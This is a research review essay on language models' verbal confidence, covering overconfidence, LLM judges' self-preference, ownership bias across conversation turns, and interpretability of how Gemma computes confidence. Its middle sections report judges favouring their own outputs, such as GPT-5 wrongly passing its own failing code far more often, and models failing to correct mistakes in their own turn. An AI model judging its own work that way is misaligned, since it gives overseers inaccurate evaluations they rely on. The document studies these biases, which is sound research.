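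Following earlier work, they counted a pair as similar if its divergence was at most .1. That limit is loose. Suppose a model chooses between only two grades, A (which counts as .9) and E (which counts as .1), and gives A a probability of 90% for one answer and 60% for another. The divergence is about .063, so the pair counts as similar, even though average confidence falls from .82 to .58. That drop of .24 is more than four times Kim and Kang's margin. The concentration of values near zero is therefore better evidence of similarity than the share of pairs within the limit.

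For TriviaQA, Seo and colleagues removed duplicates from their sampled answers, and they write that the remaining answers carry different information. But this step would leave both "Thomas Jefferson" and "President Thomas Jefferson" in the set. A good rater should be equally confident in those two, so some of the small divergences may be what a good rater would produce.

This can't explain all of their results. On MMLU and LogiQA they used the four options of each question, which are rarely paraphrases of one another. They also repeated the analysis with pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and again the distributions hardly differed. Stated confidence tended to be high for right and wrong answers alike. The finding that different answers get similar grades therefore still holds, although the TriviaQA figures may exaggerate the similarity.

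Seo and colleagues then examined the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes the current one. They used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each earlier token contributes. The answer contributed significantly less to the stated confidence than the question did. It also contributed less to the confidence than the question contributed to the answer.

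They also used integrated gradients, a method that changes a blank input step by step into the real one and adds up how much each token affects the output along the way. In their example for Gemma-2-9B, the tokens that mattered most were formatting markers and words from the instructions, such as "user" and "Provide". The answer, "Exile", was not among the top ten.

To find out whether the answer affects the model's grade, an experimenter has to change the answer, as the divergence analysis does. Rollout and integrated gradients don't quite test this. Rollout tends to credit early tokens because it traces any information the answer tokens received from the question back to the question. Integrated gradients explain why the model gave a high grade rather than the grade it would give a blank input. The instructions may well account for most of that grade, even in a model that would change it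 sharply for a different answer.

Seo and colleagues made one drastic change of that kind, replacing the answer with padding, which is filler tokens with no content. Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and Mistral-7B on LogiQA still gave mostly high grades. Models have rarely, if ever, encountered padding in place of an answer, but the result suggests that they give high grades by default, even when there is no answer to support them.

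The claim about the cause of overconfidence is harder to accept on this evidence. Ignoring the answer doesn't by itself make confidence too high, since the question-only classifier that Xia and colleagues tested never saw the answer and was still well calibrated. Before any special training, the models that Seo and colleagues tested had an AUROC between .50 and .56 on their own answers, close to chance. A rater that ignored the answer but followed difficulty would do much better, so the models' stated confidence must have lacked most of the information about the question too. The stronger evidence for Seo and colleagues' view is the training method they based on it, which made confidence depend more on the answer and reduced overconfidence.

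Stated confidence can't be completely independent of the supplied answer, because it averaged only .183 for Kim and Kang's off-type answers. Those answers were mostly paired with easier questions, so the average isn't directly comparable with the .761 for plausible wrong answers. But easier questions would be expected to raise confidence, so they probably don't explain the lower average.

The two findings fit together if a model starts from a high number and lowers it only when something about the answer looks wrong. Asked about the third president of the United States, it would lower the number for "Paris" but not for "John Adams" or a row of padding. It would also lower the number a little for a rarely used spelling of "Thomas Jefferson", which is correct but looks slightly odd. On this account, stated confidence mainly reflects whether a response looks like a possible answer to the question.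 Nearly all the answers that Seo and colleagues sampled do, because a model rarely proposes something of the wrong kind, so the grades barely vary.

An experimenter could test this hypothesis by supplying wrong answers that become steadily less plausible. If the question is who the third US president was, the answers might run from John Adams to a later president, then a British prime minister, and finally Paris. If the hypothesis is right, confidence should stay high at first and fall steeply once the answers are no longer presidents. A model that used facts about the presidency to judge the answers should give even Adams a low number.

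## The model's own answers against other models' answers

Kim and Kang found that models' confidence was .044 higher for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, even though they didn't tell the models who had written the supplied answers. Both kinds of answer are false and usually plausible, so confidence based only on correctness and plausibility would be about the same for both, and the difference needs another explanation.

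| Comparison | Questions | Lead of the model's own answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wrong answer over another model's wrong answer | 9,359 | .044 | .037 to .050 |
| Own wrong answer over the canonical reference | 9,359 | .008 | .002 to .015 |
| Own correct answer over a reference in different words | 2,904 | .005 | −.002 to .012 |

The models' average confidence in their own wrong answers was .813, only .044 higher than their confidence in other models' wrong answers. They would therefore be nearly as confident in a wrong answer if another model had given it.

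### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for a model rating its own answers higher than other models' answers is that it believes them. A model that names John Adams as the third president already favors him over Andrew Jackson, and its higher rating for Adams reflects the same preference. If so, the model should be equally confident in its own correct answer and in a reference answer that makes the same claim in different words.

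A second possibility is that stated confidence rises with familiarity, meaning how probable the text is under the model, whatever the text claims. Token confidence measures this probability, and researchers often report perplexity, which is one divided by token confidence. If familiarity matters, a model's stated confidence should be higher for an answer in its own wording than for the same answer in a less probable wording.

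Or the model may recognise that it wrote the answer and favour it for that reason. In that case it should state extra confidence in its own answer compared with any other, including a reference answer that makes the same claim.

| | Own wrong over another model's wrong | Own wrong over reference | Own correct over reworded reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief predicts | higher | higher | no difference |
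| Familiarity predicts | higher | much higher | higher |
| Recognition predicts | higher | higher | higher |
| Result | .044 | .008 | .005 |

Belief fits the results best, but the middle column is harder for it to explain. A model that believes its wrong answer should rate the reference clearly lower, and the difference of .008 is too small to separate from the effect of inserting text. The result makes more sense if belief comes in degrees, because a model that finds Adams and Jefferson almost equally plausible may write Adams and still rate both highly.

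Familiarity explains the results in the same column poorly. On questions the models got wrong, token confidence in the confidence prompt averaged .658 for their own answers and only .105 for the reference, but stated confidence hardly differed between the two. Familiarity may still matter when the wording is unusual enough, as the lower confidence in TriviaQA's aliases suggests. Kim and Kang don't report token confidence for the other models' wrong answers, so readers can't check from their figures whether the .044 tracks token confidence.

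### Is there a bonus for authorship?

The .005 is the best evidence against recognition. If a model added .044 to any answer it recognised as its own, the bonus should also appear when it got the question right and the reference merely used different words. The interval for that comparison stops at .012. Unusual wording in the reference would only widen the lead of the model's own answer, so it can't be hiding a bonus. (A reference that is more complete than the model's answer could hide one, by earning a higher rating on its merits.)

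However, there is less room for a bonus near the top of the scale. The models' average confidence in their own correct answers was .913. Suppose authorship shifts confidence by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, where the same shift changes a probability less as it gets closer to 0 or 1. The step from .769 to .813, which is the .044 lead, is then a shift of about .27:

ln(.813 / .187) − ln(.769 / .231) ≈ .27

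Subtracting the same shift from .913 leaves about .889, so we would expect a bonus of about .024 instead of .044 on the questions the models got right. The smaller bonus is still twice the upper end of the interval.

This calculation uses averages, but individual ratings can hide a bonus. If a model states 1.0 for both the reference and its own answer, the ratings can't show a bonus for its own. Greedy decoding would also hide a very small bonus. The .005 result is therefore evidence against a bonus that applies to every answer a model has written, but not against one that matters only when the model is unsure. The models were less sure on the questions in the .044 comparison.

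One could look for such a bonus among correct answers that the model was unsure of, if there are enough of them. Selecting questions where the reference answer got a low rating would itself make the model's own answer look favoured, so disagreement among several sampled answers would be a safer sign of uncertainty.

### Self-preference in models used as judges

Most research on this question comes from the related field of using language models as judges. Developers often have one model grade the outputs of others, and they worry that the judge favours its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that judges that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), found that judges favoured text with low perplexity, and attributed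 the preference for their own text to familiarity.

Later work found that answer quality explained much of the measured preference. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement of each answer from the judge's score, and *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that accounts for both answer quality and some judges being more generous than others.

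Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made the comparison closest to Kim and Kang's. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly or worse than a competitor, and measured the probability that it voted for its own answer. Then they measured the probability again with the judge's answer replaced by another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. A judge that can't tell which answer is right may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it, so they counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the original effect remained after this correction.

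The remaining difference varied across models and tasks. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B, which Kim and Kang also used, voted for its own wrong answer with a probability of 52.8%, 10.3 percentage points higher than for another model's wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points. In the news summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models, although another model had labelled which summaries were better.

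Part of the remaining preference may not reflect belief in the answer. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were noisier but consistent with the main ones. The judge agrees equally with both final answers in those pairs, so a preference for its own version has to come from the reasoning or the style.

Self-preference can persist even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, which a program could verify. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the code as it was if an unrelated model had. Most judges had much smaller ratios, and two had ratios below 1. GPT-5's result could reflect blatant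 favouritism or a real belief that the code was correct. A model that misunderstood the problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code, while a different model's mistake is easier for it to see.

### The crossed design

Suppose every model answers every question and every model then rates every answer. This is a crossed design, and it lets a researcher remove both the quality of the answers and the generosity of the raters. In an invented case with two models, A and B, the average ratings are:

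| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by A | .80 | .75 |
| Rated by B | .70 | .78 |

A gives its own answers .10 more than B gives them, but A may just be a generous rater. B gives its own answers .08 more than A's, but they may just be better. The design gets round both problems by taking each rater's preference for its own answers and averaging the two:

[(.80 − .75) + (.78 − .70)] / 2 = .065

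A's general tendency to give high ratings raises .80 and .75 equally, so it cancels in the first difference, and B's cancels in the second. If B's answers are better, the first difference falls by as much as the second rises, so answer quality cancels in the sum. The self-effect is half that sum, .065. It follows that B's answers are better by .015 and that A's ratings are generally .035 higher than B's, apart from the self-effect and answer quality.

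The calculation assumes that quality and generosity add. It also gives only an average over the two raters, so the same four numbers would arise if A had a self-effect of .13 and B had none. With more models, the self-effect is the average rating on the diagonal of the table, where each model rates itself, minus the average of all the other ratings.

Kim and Kang's data don't have this structure. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B rated one another's wrong answers, Qwen3.5-9B rated answers from those three, and Ministral-3-8B rated answers from the other four. No model rated Ministral's answers, and only Ministral rated those of Qwen3.5-9B. When there were several wrong answers, Kim and Kang used the one from the model whose name came first alphabetically, which will often have been Llama.

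Each margin compares two ratings by one model, so it isn't affected by how generously that model rates in general, but it can be affected by how convincing the answers are. For example, all five models, including Llama, might find Llama's wrong answers .05 less convincing than anyone else's, with no model favouring itself. If the other four always rated Llama's answers against their own, each would appear to favour itself by .05, and Llama would appear to disfavour itself by .05. The average over the five would be .03, though the true self-effect is zero. In a crossed design, where every model rates every other model's answers, the average would be zero. If Llama's wrong answers were more convincing than the others', the error would go the other way and .044 would be too low.

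Two of the five models are Qwen models and two are from Mistral AI. If models favour answers from their own family, some of the supplied answers benefit too, and the .044 understates the effect.

### What crossed studies found

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. This gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

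Ranks, unlike raw scores, remove differences in the judges' generosity, because every judge has the same eight places to assign. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Ranks do exaggerate a judge's preference for its own answers a little, because raising its own answer pushes the other seven down. This accounts for about an eighth of the 1.22.

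These judges were still rating medical advice they would also give, so belief in that advice could explain the result. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model wrote each answer for 200 of the questions, the effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. If judges favoured their own answers mainly because they recognised them, revealing the names should have increased the effect.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style and factual claims from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the generosity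 of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, the effect of a judge rating its own selections was .003. With those two judges included, it was .181, but it was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary from judge to judge.

Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had recognisable preferences among story elements and its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. I would not draw so strong a conclusion about text in general, because a model doesn't assign a probability to a shuffled list of someone else's sentences in the way it does to a sentence it wrote.

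*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, so the descriptions could differ in style but not in the underlying facts. Models picked their own descriptions over the human ones only .019 more often than the crossed design would predict if they did not favour their own text, with an interval from −.008 to .046. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of .034 or more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the five, so newer models may differ.

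Żatuchin applied the same calculation to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The self-effect was .148, barely significant. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question restates the answer it would already give, so, as Żatuchin points out, the study can't separate the effect of a model having written the passage from the effect of the passage matching its existing answer.

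| Crossed study | What the models judged | Could belief favour the model's own text? | Self-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Clinical answers | Yes | 1.22 of 7 possible positions |
| Tan and colleagues, reanalysed by Żatuchin | Passages answering a question | Yes | .148 in preference for the written passage |
| Five-model experiment, reanalysed by Żatuchin | Descriptions of one item from the same facts | Hardly | .019 in share of choices, not significant |
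| Chae and colleagues | Selections of story elements | No factual belief | .003 on a 7-point scale, not significant |

The effect is clear when a model's own text also expresses its beliefs, and undetectable when it doesn't. Four studies with different models and tasks aren't conclusive, but the pattern suggests that belief explains the effect.

A crossed comparison can also test whether models judge their own answers more accurately than other models' answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict which answers were correct. The two models did about equally well on Qwen's answers, and also on Llama's, so neither seemed to have information about its own mistakes that the other lacked.

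### Can models recognise their own answers?

The evidence that models recognise their own text is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a passage, and their guesses were close to chance. Most rarely claimed any text as their own. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), however, cites earlier tests in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another of Kim and Kang's models, recognised its own writing across several tasks. Lindsey describes a study by Davidson and colleagues that may explain some of the disagreement. When asked to pick out their own answer, models in that study picked the one they thought best.

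Models can also react to their own text without identifying it. G. and Lindsey found that models had lower entropy when reading their own writing, even when every model wrote as a pirate, so the effect doesn't depend on the usual assistant style.

Small changes of wording can weaken self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer, and less likely to prefer it when it was the worse one. Synonyms don't change what the answer claims, so the judge's belief in the claim doesn't easily explain this. But they also make the text less probable, so familiarity explains the result just as well as recognition does. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control to a similar experiment, only one of three models still favoured its own wrong answers.

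All of these studies used longer texts than Kim and Kang did. If two models both answer "John Adams", the text doesn't show which model wrote it. With answers this short, a model's recognition of its own answer is hard to distinguish from its belief that the answer is correct. Any separate effect of authorship would have to come from outside the answer, such as from whose turn in the conversation it appears in.

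## The same answer in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn contains it. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They placed each of a question's four options once in the assistant's turn, as the model's answer, and once in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage and as a verbal grade.

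Every model was more confident in answers that appeared in the assistant's turn. The table shows by how much.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .134 | .081 | .237 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .110 | .015 | .025 |
| Qwen3 4B | .164 | .195 | .416 |
| Qwen3 30B | .070 | .354 | .461 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .312 | .121 | .273 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .158 | .321 | .198 |
| Average | .158 | .181 | .268 |

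All 18 differences are statistically significant, but they vary widely in size. Moving the answer hardly affected Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and grades, but it shifted Qwen3 30B's grades by nearly half the scale. The larger Llama model shifted less than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did so only on P(True).

The researchers repeated the test without answer options, asking the model to rate a single answer to each question from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also ran the multiple-choice version on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

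| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU without options, six open models | .075 | .165 | .196 |
| GSM8K, six open models | .195 | .101 | .135 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | .094 | .080 | .109 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | .076 | .112 | .222 |

Average confidence was higher in the assistant's turn than in the user's turn in all 72 combinations of open model, task and method, although some differences were below .02. Results were most uneven on GSM8K, where P(True) was more than .36 higher for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 4B but only .022 higher for Gemma 3 27B.

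The percentages and grades may differ from those a user would see. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the log-probability of each possible reply, subtracted its log-probability in a prompt without the question, and recorded the reply with the highest result. This corrects for a preference for short labels, but it can select a grade the model would rarely write. If the probability of "very high" fell from 90% without the question to 80% with it, while that of "low" rose from 1% to 3%, the method would record "low". The shift in ordinary replies could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured.

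### Four options that add up to more than 100%

Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was roughly 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's turn. The lower figure in each range seems to be for P(True) and the higher one for the percentages, because the two lower figures differ by 63 points and the two higher ones by 72, which are about four times .158 and .181.

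The probabilities that Kim and Kang's models gave to incompatible answers also added up to more than 1, but those models rated each answer without seeing the other. That can't explain the result here, because the prompt listed all four options every time. *B-score* (2025) similarly reports that over ten runs of the same question, GPT-4o's stated confidence was nearly the same whichever answer it rated.

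A total closer to 100% doesn't show that a model can identify the correct option, because a model that gives 25% to each of four options also has a total of 100%.

### Ownership bias or deference to the user?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this ownership bias arises because a model implicitly trusts its own answers, as if it would have answered differently had it not been confident. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A model that deferred to the user would be more confident in an answer from the user's turn, but the models tested were more confident when the same answer was in their own turn.

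This rules out simple deference as the main influence in these prompts, but it isn't much of a test of sycophancy, because the user never claims that the answer is right. The user only presents a question with an answer and asks how confident the model is in that answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes between asking the model to consider an answer, saying that the user believes it, and attributing it to an authority such as a senior physician. The prompts here are closest to the first. A fairer test would have the user endorse the answer, as in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which compares uncertainty estimates with and without a user's suggestion.

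A model can also favour its own answer and still lose too much confidence in it when challenged. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Gemma 3 12B was .21 more confident in its first answer when it could see that answer than when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence with rescaled probabilities of the answer letters, which is a form of token confidence. When the first answer was hidden and another model supposedly disagreed with it, confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule implies it should have.

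Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told models that their answers were incorrect. The models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they had been confident in, but they also gave up some of those answers and defended some they had little confidence in. A model's confidence in an answer therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a challenge.

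A bigger problem for the ownership explanation is that the model wrote none of the answers. The experimenters inserted them all in both conditions and varied who appeared to have given them. A model would choose only one of the four options, so it would have rejected three quarters of the answers in the assistant's turn.

If models trusted their own answers, we might expect confidence to increase most for the options they would have chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plot right and wrong options separately, but not chosen and unchosen ones. The increase was largest for a group of wrong options that got almost no confidence in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's. Few of these can have been the models' own choices, because the models chose the right option on 58% to 83% of the questions and so would have picked only 6% to 14% of all wrong options. However, options that already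 had high confidence had less room to rise, which may explain part of the pattern.

A simpler explanation is that models imitate how conversations usually go. People seldom give an answer and then say they have no confidence in it, and assistants in training data probably do so even less often. A model may therefore state fairly high confidence in an answer placed in its turn, even if it would have answered differently. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could compare options the model would have chosen with options it would have rejected, matched on the confidence it states when they appear in the user's turn. If the model trusts its own answers, moving the options to the assistant's turn should raise its confidence more for those it would have chosen, whereas imitation should raise it about equally for both.

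### The prompts also differ in wording

In the full prompts for percentages and grades, the assistant and user versions differ in wording as well as in which turn contains the answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the turn as the only difference. In the assistant version, the user tells the model to answer the question, the assistant's turn contains the option, and the user then asks in a second message how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, the user introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", gives the option and asks about "the answer" in a single message.

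The word "your" could raise confidence by itself, because it identifies the answer as the model's own. The phrase "(with answer)" might shift the difference between the turns in the opposite direction, since it could suggest that the answer comes from an answer key. Testing both wordings in both turns would show how much each contributes to the difference.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model who wrote a text matters less than which turn the text appears in. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), naming the writer typically changed a model's average ratings by no more than half a point out of 10. Ratings shifted much more when the model rated text from its own earlier turn. Naming a source can still affect a model's answers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models earlier answers from friends, experts or other language models, and concluded that human experts had more influence than other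 models. That experiment measured yes-or-no choices, so it doesn't show whether naming an expert would change stated confidence.

### The same mistake in both turns

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication with stated confidence yet. The closest experiment is in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which measured whether models correct mistakes. It placed the same mistake in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and let the model continue. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the mistake was in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting it when the mistake was in the assistant's turn.

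Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the assistant's turn / accuracy with it in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message would recover from about 28% of mistakes in its own turn.

The wording was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain this result. Tsui also found evidence that the models' internal representation of the turn affects their behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two placements, then subtracted it while the model was processing a mistake in its own turn. This made the models correct more mistakes, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect.

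However, Tsui's two conditions also differ in that the model has to interrupt its own reply to correct a mistake in the assistant's turn, whereas it can correct a mistake in the user's message in a new reply. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in a new user message, which gives the model an opportunity to reconsider. Models can use this opportunity when the mistake is obvious. In one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. When the model could answer again, it changed the inserted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answers.

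The effect may also be smaller for a model's own mistakes. When Tsui put such mistakes in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In many of the other cases, the models may have been unable to find the right answer, so moving the mistake couldn't help. A model often can find the right answer when the mistake has been inserted. Most of the wrong options in the MMLU test are inserted mistakes, so the test may overstate how much the assistant's turn raises a model's confidence in its own mistakes.

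Reasoning may reduce the effect too. Tsui found little or no blind spot in models that reason before they answer. After a mistake in the assistant's turn, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reached the right answer in 10.4% of cases with reasoning switched off and 84.5% with it on. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence directly after the prompt, before the model could reason. Ownership bias might shrink if the model could reason first, but neither study tested this.

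### Better calibration or lower confidence?

Calibration was better when the answer was in the user's turn. On average, ECE was lower by .098 for P(True), .179 for percentages and .261 for verbal grades. But only one option in four is correct, and confidence was far too high to begin with, so almost any reduction in confidence would improve ECE.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of .8 to every option. Its ECE is .8 − .25 = .55. If it assigns .6 instead, its ECE falls to .35, although it still can't distinguish a right option from a wrong one. The four confidences add up to 320% in the first case and 240% in the second, very close to the 315% and 243% that the real percentages seem to add up to.

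If confidence starts above accuracy in every bin and doesn't fall below it in any, ECE falls by the same amount as average confidence. This nearly holds for the percentages, where confidence fell by .181 and ECE by .179, and for the grades, where they fell by .268 and .261. P(True) fell by .158, but its ECE fell by only .098. For Qwen3 4B, P(True) fell by .164 and its ECE by only .002, so some of its P(True) values must have become too low.

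ECE therefore can't show whether confidence tracks correctness better in the user's turn. AUROC could, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report neither AUROC nor any other ranking measure. They do report the Brier score, which partly depends on discrimination. With one option in four correct, it can be written as

Brier = .1875 + (c̄ − .25)² + Var(c) − 2 × Cov(c, y)

where c̄ is average confidence, Var(c) is the variance of confidence, and Cov(c, y) is its covariance with correctness, which is positive when right options receive higher confidence. Lowering every confidence by the same amount changes only the term (c̄ − .25)².

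Average confidence can exceed .25 by at most the ECE, which limits how much a uniform drop in confidence could have improved each model's Brier score. The last column gives the average of these limits, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Fall in confidence | Fall in ECE | Fall in Brier score | Most that a uniform drop could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | .158 | .098 | .088 | .085 |
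| Percentage | .181 | .179 | .195 | .191 |
| Verbal grade | .268 | .261 | .252 | .189 |

For percentages, a uniform drop in confidence could explain nearly the whole improvement. The average for P(True) is similar, but the models differ. For Llama 3.1 70B, the Brier score improved by .067, and a uniform drop could explain at most .013 of that. For verbal grades, a uniform drop can't explain at least .06 of the average improvement. The grades may have tracked correctness more closely in the user's turn, or they may have varied less for reasons unrelated to correctness.

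The strongest evidence of better tracking comes from the two Qwen3 models. Their verbal grades had Brier scores of .060 and .064 in the user's turn, compared with .476 and .492 in the assistant's. To score that low, they must have given right options at least .42 more confidence than wrong ones on average (the minimum gap is 1 − √(Brier / .1875)). That is more than seven times the .056 gap that Kim and Kang found between right answers and plausible wrong ones, although many wrong options on MMLU may be easier to reject.

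But these scores are surprisingly good. Qwen3 4B chose the right option on 73% of the questions. If it had given a confidence of 1 to its chosen option and 0 to the other three, its Brier score would have been .135, more than twice the reported .060. When the same model stated percentages in the user's turn, its score was .376. The correction for label probabilities may partly explain the good scores, but someone would need to check the individual ratings before relying on the result.

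Most of the other scores are poor even in the user's turn. A model that always said 25% would have a Brier score of .1875. Of the 18 combinations of model and method, only five beat that score in the user's turn, and only one did in the assistant's turn. All six of these results came from methods other than stating a percentage.

### Moving the answer as a remedy

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose reducing a model's overconfidence by copying its answer into a user message and asking for the model's confidence there. The method requires no training and works with any chat model.

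| Average ECE on MMLU | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | .096 | .393 | .340 |
| After, answer in the assistant's turn | .288 | .608 | .501 |
| After, answer in the user's turn | .190 | .429 | .240 |

Instruction tuning makes P(True) and percentages less well calibrated. Moving the answer to the other turn reverses about half of that loss for P(True) and most of it for percentages. With the answer moved, verbal grades are better calibrated than they were before instruction tuning.

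The benefit could be smaller or negative in normal use, because a model normally rates only the answer it chose, which is right much more often than one time in four. Suppose a model gives all its answers a confidence of .9 and 80% of them are correct. If moving the answer lowered confidence by .268, the average for verbal grades, confidence would fall to .632 and the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from .10 to about .17.

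The tests without answer options are closer to normal use, and in these too, ECE was lower when the answer was in the user's turn, by .063 to .181 on average. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't make clear where the rated answers came from. If many were wrong, lower confidence would again have reduced ECE almost automatically.

The remedy helps if the main problem is that the confidence numbers are too high. A developer with enough labelled examples could also correct that by subtracting a suitable amount from each number. But lowering every number equally doesn't change how the model ranks the answers, so it doesn't help with choosing between two answers or deciding which ones to send to an expert.

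Repeating Kim and Kang's comparison with the answers in the user's turn would show whether the ranking improves. If putting the answers in the assistant's turn raised confidence in right and wrong answers equally, the margin should stay at about .056. If it raised confidence in wrong answers more, as the plot of the MMLU options suggests, the margin should grow.

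## What the model computes when it states its confidence

Moving an answer from one turn to another changes the number a model gives, but it doesn't reveal how the model arrived at that number. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can look inside and alter the computation directly. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. (They all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.)

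One question is when the model computes its confidence. It might do so only when asked, using the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it reaches the end, and retrieve that evaluation if asked later.

The researchers also examined what the model's stated confidence is based on, using a distinction from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the choice. In a language model, that signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and stated confidence would express those probabilities. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards, so the system can detect that an answer it has just given is probably wrong.

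Kim and Kang's results count against the first-order account, because their models had far higher token confidence in their own wrong answers than in the reference answers but stated almost the same confidence in both.

### Following the signal

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (Gemma 3 27B has 62). Each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

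The prompt in the main experiments contained, in order, a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and "Confidence:". At the line break, the model has read the answer but not the request for a grade. If the activations there influence the grade, the model must have started evaluating the answer before reading that request.

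Kumaran and colleagues tested this in five ways.

*Steering* adds a pattern to the activations. The pattern for confidence was the average of the activations for 25 answers with the highest grade minus the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern doesn't simply separate right from wrong. At the line break, adding the pattern raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting the pattern lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

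*Patching* disrupts a run of the model, then restores the original activations in one place. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over many answers, confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the original activations in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the line break, but none at the next token.

(The fall to the lowest grade is interesting in itself, because Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B kept giving mostly high grades when Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding. Either Gemma doesn't start from a high default, or an averaged answer looks more wrong to a model than an empty one.)

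*Noising* replaces the activations at one spot with an average over many prompts, to test whether the model's output depends on the original activations. Noising at the line break partly disrupted the grades.

*Swapping* copies activations from one prompt into another. Copying line-break activations from a prompt that had received a low grade into one that had received a high grade lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between prompts with similar grades had less effect, so the change wasn't just caused by inserting activations from another prompt.

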